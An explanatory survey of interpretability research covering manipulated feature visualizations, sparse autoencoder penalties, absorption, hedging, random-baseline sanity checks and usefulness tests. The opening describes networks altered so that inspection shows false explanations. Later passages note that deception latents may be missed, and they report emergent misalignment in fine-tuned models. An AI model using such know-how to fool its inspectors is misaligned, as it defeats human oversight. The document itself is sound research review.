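Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that feature visualization gave false results. In GoogLeNet, they built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. A small added classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualization in progress and shuts off one of two branches, so photographs reach the unit through the feather branch and visualizations through the donut branch. Altering every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

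A second trick needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added computations that output zero unless the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualization, but the network's accuracy did not change.

Few networks contain such traps, so they also checked an ordinary GoogLeNet. They fed visualizations of class units back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the level between photographs of the same class and 0 is the level between photographs of different classes. The similarity between a class's visualization and its photographs was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

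A visualization of "cat" therefore activates the class unit through largely different features than a photograph of a cat does. The mismatch extends into layers that respond to parts of objects, so it is not limited to early-layer differences in color or texture, which might be harmless. The check covered only the method from *Feature Visualization*. VITAL would probably do better, but a good score would be weaker evidence because its objective already makes the activations resemble those of photographs.

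Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the images that activate a unit most and least cannot guarantee good predictions of its activation on other images. Between 0 and 1, the functions x and x²⁰ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.01. No choice of prior avoids this problem if the explanation consists only of the two extremes. However, the proof concerns the worst case, and people can often predict the activation of real units from such images, with 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' study.

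### Why use a prior at all

Both tricks work because the visualizations differ from photographs, which is also the main argument for a prior. An unregularized image is an input that the network never receives in ordinary use, and the unit's response to it may have little to do with what the unit does in practice. If the goal is to find what activates the unit among natural images, a prior is part of defining that goal.

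For someone who wants to know how an attacker could activate the unit, however, the noisy image is the relevant one, and a prior would hide it. A prior that favors natural-looking images can also hide a network's mistakes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require an image whose spectrum differs from that of photographs, which MACO cannot produce. Zhou and colleagues warn that their prior may miss evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural.

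### Swapping the prior and the network

A swap test can help show whether a detail in the picture came from the network or the prior. The researcher first keeps the network and changes the prior, for example by using a generator trained on different photographs. The researcher then keeps the prior and changes the network, including to a version with random weights. Each search should reach a similarly high share of its unit's maximum activation, because a weaker search lets the prior determine more of the picture.

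| New prior, same network | Same prior, random network | Likely source of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | Disappears | The network |
| Disappears | Stays | The prior |
| Disappears | Disappears | The two together |
| Stays | Stays | Something both priors share |

For the lawn mower, a second generator could be trained on photographs of mowers in shops. If the grass disappears and the activation stays as high, the first generator probably supplied the grass. If the grass remains, the unit probably responds to it, provided that the second generator would be unlikely to draw grass otherwise.

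Zhou and colleagues ran part of this test when they replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces. One picture-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another hardly changed. They conclude that readers should interpret the explanations relative to the chosen prior. But the scores do not show which details changed, so people would also need to describe the pictures blind.

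*Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), which reconstructs what people saw from recordings of their brain activity, compares priors more directly. For a croissant, a dalmatian, an orange and a sailboat, it uses three methods to search for images that match the same target features: changing the pixels directly, fitting an untrained generator, and using a diffusion model. It also runs each method on two sets of target features, those of the original photograph and those predicted from the brain recordings. Details that appear only with the diffusion model probably come from its prior.

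Nguyen and colleagues used one generator to visualize CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and a ResNet. The generator had learned to invert CaffeNet's activations, and the pictures got worse as the network's design moved further from CaffeNet's. The network therefore affects the result, but the pictures could have got worse because the generator matched the other networks poorly or because gradients are harder to pass through deeper networks. All three networks were also trained on ImageNet, so they may share real features. A network with random weights would be a clearer control.

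The test has limits because two priors trained on ordinary photographs may both add grass under a mower, and a narrow prior may be unable to produce what the unit detects. The researcher can check the result on real images by replacing the grass in photographs of mowers with pavement, adding grass where there was none, and measuring how the unit's activation changes.

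## How sparsity penalties shape a learned dictionary

Feature visualization explains one unit at a time, but many units respond to several unrelated things, so no single description fits them. One proposed cause is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A layer with 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up parts of others.

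Overlap between features does less harm when they are rarely active together. Suppose two features share a single number h, with the first adding its value to h and the second subtracting its own. Then max(0, h) gives the first feature and max(0, −h) gives the second, except when both are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 1 input in 10,000. A linear readout of h, without the max step, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

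A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features from the activations alone. With an L1 penalty on its latent activations f, the encoder, decoder and loss for the model's activations x are:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

Each column of the dictionary D has length 1. Without that rule, training could halve every latent activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂.

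The dictionary usually has many more columns than x has entries, so many choices of f can rebuild the same x. Researchers expect sparsity to pick out the right one because a model probably represents only a few concepts at a time. For the word "Canada", *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests the concepts "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If the activation is a sum of a few such directions, the sparsest accurate description may well be the true one. But the penalty depends only on how many latents are active or how strongly, and a dictionary can sometimes lower it by using directions that differ from the features the model uses.

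### Four ways to enforce sparsity

Designs later than L1 control the number of active latents more directly.

| Method | Which latents stay active | What the researcher sets |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | All with a positive encoder output | A penalty on the sum of activations |
| TopK | The K largest for each token | K |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch of tokens | The average number per token |
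| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each latent | A penalty on the number of active latents |

Suppose the encoder's outputs are 5, 3 and 2 for one token and 1, 0.4 and 0.3 for another. With K = 2, TopK keeps 5 and 3 for the first token and 1 and 0.4 for the second. BatchTopK also keeps four outputs, but it takes the largest across both tokens (5, 3, 2 and 1), so a token with more content can use more latents. JumpReLU applies a separate threshold to each latent. The number of active latents changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so JumpReLU training uses an approximate one.

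Large dictionaries also tend to contain dead latents, which stop firing and so learn little. Shi and colleagues report that without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in large TopK dictionaries died. Starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and training dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error cut this share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

### Shrinkage

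An L1 penalty makes latent activations too small. Suppose a feature has strength s and its latent has activation z. The loss is

(s − z)² + λz

For a feature of strength s and activation z, the loss (s − z)² + λz has slope −2(s − z) + λ, which is zero at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, because the loss is 0.19 there and 0.20 at the correct activation of 1. A feature weaker than 0.1 gets an activation of zero.

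An L0 penalty avoids shrinkage but, as in the sparse version of SmoothGrad, drops everything weaker than √λ, which is about 0.45 here.

Gated SAEs apply the L1 penalty only to the decision about whether a latent fires, and compute its activation separately. Shi and colleagues report that this removed the overall shrinkage in the main tests. At many places in the models, Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity. Most of the improvement came from better directions, so L1 had distorted the directions as well as the size of the activations. But in a blinded comparison, people found the latents about as interpretable as before.

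### Absorption

Sparsity can also change when a latent fires. Let p be a general feature, such as "starts with S", and c a specific feature that occurs only when p does, such as the word "short". Suppose their directions are orthogonal and both features have strength 1. Using a separate latent for each feature gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. A merged latent with direction (p + c)/√2 and activation √2 also reconstructs p + c perfectly, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Merging reduces an L0 penalty from 2λ to λ, and under TopK it frees a place for another latent.

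The general latent therefore does not fire when the specific one does, which researchers call absorption. Merging c and p into one latent adds no reconstruction error only because c never occurs without p. On an input with c alone, the merged latent would reconstruct half of c and add half of p, for a squared error of 0.5.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty on four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent came to include the general feature's direction. The latents for the other two features stayed correct.

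Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a public SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to detect words starting with S, but on "short" a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model still represented the first letter of "short", even though the dictionary's "starts with S" latent did not fire.

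To measure how common this is, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a word's first letter from the activations. They looked for words the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for that letter. A word counted as absorbed if another latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect on the answer than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

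Every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, and wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to such cases. Absorption can mislead readers because the latent's strongest examples still look consistent. If a latent appears to detect deception, inspecting the texts on which it fires cannot show which deceptive texts it misses.

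Absorption is one of several related distortions. A general feature can split completely into specific latents, as when an SAE has separate latents for capital and lower-case L. Two independent features can also merge into one latent if they often occur together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

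### Nested dictionaries and other remedies

Bussmann and colleagues address absorption by adding a second kind of constraint. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and each must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the nested dictionaries contained the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size.

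In the example of p and c, suppose the inner dictionary holds only the general latent. If that latent is inactive when c is present, the inner dictionary fails to reconstruct p, which adds 1 to its squared error. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2 at both levels, the inactivity and the merger together reduce the penalty by only about 0.32, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss.

The table compares the two designs with an average of 40 active latents per token.

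| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell substantially with a small loss in reconstruction, though training took about 50% longer. The evidence is narrower than it looks in the table, because first letters are only one kind of feature. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on board games, where researchers know the true features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested SAEs don't necessarily learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. *HiPACE* (2026) works out when a Matryoshka SAE represents a specific feature. If the general feature already has its own latent, a specific latent of strength α fires only when the L0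 penalty is below α².

Other remedies add a second prior, a penalty on redundancy, to correct the side effects of the sparsity prior. OrtSAE penalizes similar directions in the dictionary. *C²R* (2026) argues that absorption occurs in the encoder, which determines when latents fire, and penalizes redundant activations instead.

### Hedging

An SAE that cannot use enough latents distorts its directions in another way. Suppose it can use only one latent per input. Feature a occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature b on another 40%, always with strength 1. A latent that points exactly along a misses b whenever b is present, so its average squared error is 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a latent pointing along 0.6a + 0.4b reduces this error to 0.154, because it is slightly wrong on both kinds of input but avoids the large error on one of them. Researchers call this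 kind of mixing "hedging." In this example, a separate latent for a + b would remove the error completely, but that would be absorption.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general result for SAEs without biases. Suppose the dictionary is correct except that the latent for feature i is tilted by a small amount ε toward feature j. On inputs that contain both features but where the sparsity limit keeps latent j inactive, the tilt lowers the squared error by about 2ε · mᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the features' strengths. On all other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to ε². So whenever some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, a small enough tilt lowers the overall error, and gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary.

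The proof assumes only that the features sometimes occur together, but in the experiments uncorrelated features did not mix, and features that tended not to occur together mixed with a minus sign. The decoder bias c, which the proof leaves out, probably explains the difference. It can supply a missing feature's average strength, so mixing that feature into a latent helps only with the part of its strength that rises or falls with that latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) observed such a bias in *Feature Hedging*, where the decoder bias of a one-latent SAE contained the missing feature at strength 0.2 and the feature was present on 20% of inputs.

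Negative mixing could make latents hard to interpret, because most topics have little to do with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

### When the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

Researchers often compare SAEs at the same L0 and prefer the one with the lower reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this practice on a toy model with 50 known, correlated features in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 features were active at once. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 11 learned the features exactly.

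With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE would therefore look better on the usual plot, even though all its latents mixed several features. The error measured how well each dictionary could reconstruct the input with too few latents, and mixing features helps reduce that error.

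Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18. When L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still found the right features, but when it rose from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 for a wide range of penalty weights, so they may be less sensitive to a poor choice of weight.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. In the toy model, the dictionary's directions overlapped least, on average, at the true L0. The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and measured the same overlap. In both models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on more than 100 tasks in which a simple classifier detects a concept from a few latents. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had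 an L0 below 100.

The agreement between the two signs is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but 200 is not a measurement of the true L0. Choosing the L0 with the least overlap assumes that the model's features are nearly at right angles to each other. The minimum was also broad in one layer of Gemma, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad settings. *A is for Absorption* found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in Gemma's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in its later ones, though the results varied by letter. The best L0 may differ between features, so one setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

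Hedging also occurs when a dictionary has too few latents in total. To measure this, *Feature Hedging* added 64 new latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should change along the new one's. This happened more than expected by chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, though much less in wide dictionaries. Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging, but it also increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off because their inner dictionaries are narrow.

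In a dictionary with a single latent, the reconstruction error causes hedging even without a sparsity penalty: the latent includes part of a second, correlated feature. A strong L1 penalty can prevent hedging when the two features are only weakly correlated, because including part of the second feature makes the latent fire more often, which the penalty discourages.

### What sparsity can recover

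There are good mathematical reasons to look for sparse codes. Suppose we know the dictionary, and two different codes with at most k active latents each rebuild the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. If no 2k directions in the dictionary can cancel in this way, only one such code exists. In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad showed that this holds if

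k < ½ · (1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between them. With μ = 0.1, a code with up to five active latents is unique. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have μ = 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active latent. If all three are equally active they cancel, and the activation looks as if no feature were present.

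For 200 active latents, μ would have to be below about 0.0025. When directions greatly outnumber the m dimensions, guarantees based on μ hold for at most about √m active latents, though Shi and colleagues note that stronger conditions on the dictionary can raise that limit.

These results also assume a known dictionary, whereas an SAE has to learn its own. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data can determine the features even when there are more features than dimensions. The proof requires, among other conditions, that each activation contains a limited number of features and that the features' directions are nearly at right angles to each other. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap, but that some features shrink or vanish when these conditions are not met.

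An SAE's encoder is also weaker than the methods in many recovery theorems. Those methods search for the sparsest code separately for each activation, while the encoder only multiplies by a matrix and applies a threshold. Some researchers defend this limit by arguing that the model itself can probably use only features that are easy to read, but they did not test this argument.

The toy experiments fit the theory: SAEs recovered independent features, and also correlated ones when L0 was right. Features in language are often correlated and hierarchical, which makes them harder to recover, and some may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, though they note that researchers dispute this interpretation. Good scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found a model's features, because dictionaries that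 stay close to their random starting directions do nearly as well on several common tests.

### Sparsity in the model's own weights

An SAE gives a sparse description of a model whose own computation may not be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the model itself sparse. They trained small language models on Python code and, at every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which a researcher could follow one by one.

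They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with all other parts fixed at their average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction error. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the task.

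The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size.

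A list of the nonzero weights describes such a model exactly, with no reconstruction error. The circuits are still approximations, because the search for them balances size against performance on the task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing parts of the model at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Some nodes still serve several unrelated purposes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

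The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues expect that these models will probably never match the most capable ones. As with networks trained to have smooth gradients, the explanation is accurate for a model that few people would choose to use.

To learn about dense models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks that translate activations between the two. In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal to single and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests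 used the same four-layer dense model and signals that the researchers had picked by hand, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger models.

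## Comparing trained sparse dictionaries with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an SAE latent described as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". It looks like a concept that training found in the language model, even though the SAE had to keep part of its weights at or near random values. Comparing ordinary SAEs with partly random ones can show how much of the ordinary SAEs' readability comes from what they learned. Researchers usually make the comparison with three scores.

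In automated interpretability scoring, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Sparse probing picks the one or few latents that best separate texts with a known property from texts without it, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the property from those latents. Causal editing copies some latent activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and tests whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts alone.

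Guessing scores 0.5 on the first two. An edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5, because it makes none of the intended changes but preserves all the other facts.

### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and the correct average sparsity, then compared each true direction with the nearest one in the dictionary.

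When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. All four recovered mostly common features, so they missed a smaller share of feature activity than these recovery rates suggest. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% for about 99%. But a researcher looking for signs of deception may be interested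 in a rare feature.

TopK's success shows that a stricter prior can help when it is close to the truth. TopK fixes the number of active features at 20 per input, while the true number varied around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK requires only an average of 20, which matched the true average, but this looser rule left room for other dictionaries that reconstruct well. Crowding also matters, since BatchTopK learned every feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, which had only 50 features in 100 dimensions. TopK's advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random versions of TopK also scored close to the trained one.

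### Freezing parts of the dictionary

For the test on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared them with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every dictionary direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
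- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions can adapt.

The baselines' headline scores are close to those of trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, these scores come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines came this close on every measure. The table gives average results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

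| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, directions matched to activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

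The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on probing contained some information about real activations, because its random directions had the same covariance. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs did significantly better than frozen ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they explained more variance in all 30. Each average came from only three runs, so the tests could easily have missed small differences. The baselines are therefore better described as close to trained SAEs than as equally good.

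### What the baselines can still learn

A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, and turning it the full 37 degrees toward that feature raises the cosine to about 0.6. Although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature exactly, training can still bring it much closer to one.

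The results suggest that it does. Letting the decoder's random starting directions turn by just 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95) raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68, compared with a decoder completely frozen at the same kind of random directions. This also supports Korznikov and colleagues' main point, since an SAE can evidently get a good editing score with directions that match the model's features only loosely.

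Both decoder baselines also have a trained encoder. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, so these scores still reflect a trained component when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for these scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

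Similar scores can also mean that the tests are too weak to distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. At the other two places in the models, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. Doing nothing would score about the same, so the similar scores there are weak evidence about the quality of the dictionaries.

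*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. Because the scores varied, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it reaches 0.035 on one-latent probing or 0.016 on interpretability. The paper also tested probing on artificial data with known features. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected individual features with over 99% accuracy, although the dictionaries' average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

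More training data doesn't improve every score. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training on 500 million tokens instead of 5 million raised the interpretability score from 0.69 to 0.78, but the probing score fell from 0.71 to 0.68 and the editing score stayed at 0.49.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and that description fits this evidence. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE also train the three baselines and report the gap between the SAE and each baseline on every score. No one seems to have published a dedicated reply to the paper so far.

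### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs but randomized the language model, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image classifiers. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each SAE, another language model described 100 latents and then judged whether the words highlighted in new texts activated the latent.

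The scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped in the largest model, but the randomized networks scored lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, and the scores fell to about chance.

A likely explanation is that a random network keeps much of the structure of its input. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the features' directions but not which features are active. Words behave somewhat like such features, because each position in a text contains only one of many possible words. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "percent" in a random network, and the description of that latent will be correct.

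In that case, the SAE may be describing the random network faithfully, but it would be a mistake to take the score as evidence of a learned concept. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to how the scoring worked.

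### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. If SAEs find the model's own features, the seed should not matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the two SAEs' latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

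The SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their latents, and those for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Many of these were readable. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but its closest match in another SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the model's features.

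The result is also evidence that SAEs learn something, since two dictionaries of random directions would share almost no latents by this standard. More training increased the overlap. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with little training, agreement between seeds can be within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries even when the reconstruction error seems to have leveled off.

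In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They also compared ways of enforcing sparsity.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
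| L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible dictionary but the worst reconstruction. Reproducible latents can still be wrong, because every run may share the same distortion, such as shrinkage or absorption. The reproducibility ranking also depends on the model. In the vision model DINOv2, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found more agreement between seeds for TopK SAEs (average match 0.88) than for SAEs with ordinary ReLU units (0.75).

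Removing the stable latents from Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which fire less often. The unstable latents more often responded to surface details, such as fragments of words, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Similarly, two maps can describe the same plain even if they have no axis in common, because one uses north and east and the other northeast and northwest.

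When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the latents that were stable across seeds disappeared, but interpretability scores could still be high. Agreement between seeds is therefore a useful second control, at least for this model, because it can differ between trained and random weights even when interpretability scores are high for both.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

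Researchers can also test a dictionary on a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests whether SAEs help to train classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activations. If latents correspond to the model's concepts, sparsity would be a helpful prior, because a classifier that uses 16 latents should need fewer examples than one that has to search thousands of raw activations.

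They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines, and used the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once from five standard methods and once from those five plus SAE classifiers. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers also did not improve average performance when examples were scarce or one class was rare.

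In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues write that they still consider it reasonable to work on more ambitious versions of SAEs, but they distinguish this from believing that current SAEs work well.

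Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar negative result in 2025. They tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in user prompts that differ from the training examples, and the SAEs underperformed. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

How well a model can be steered can depend heavily on the particular dictionary. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries for a model of astronomical images. Thirteen of them steered the model worse than a baseline that needs only one subtraction. Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would steer better.

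These are fair tests of usefulness, but they favor the simpler methods because a classifier can be trained on labeled examples to find the best direction for the task, while an SAE learns its directions without those labels. An SAE that loses such a comparison is not the best tool for detecting a property that the researcher can already label, but its latents may still be meaningful.

### Findings confirmed outside the dictionary

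SAEs may be more useful when researchers don't know what to look for, as Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Researchers can then check a discovery without relying on the latent's description.

Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples can start to give harmful answers on many subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's latents before and after such training and found one associated with toxic characters. Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down reduced the retrained model's misbehavior. This change in behavior is much stronger evidence than a readable label, but it doesn't show that the latent is the only good description, since another method might find a similar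 direction.

Kantamneni and colleagues list three earlier successes from 2024. SAE latents helped to find and remove bias in classifiers, identify misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and stop a language model from writing regular expressions when labeled data was scarce. They caution that each study examined a single case and the comparisons with other methods varied in rigor.

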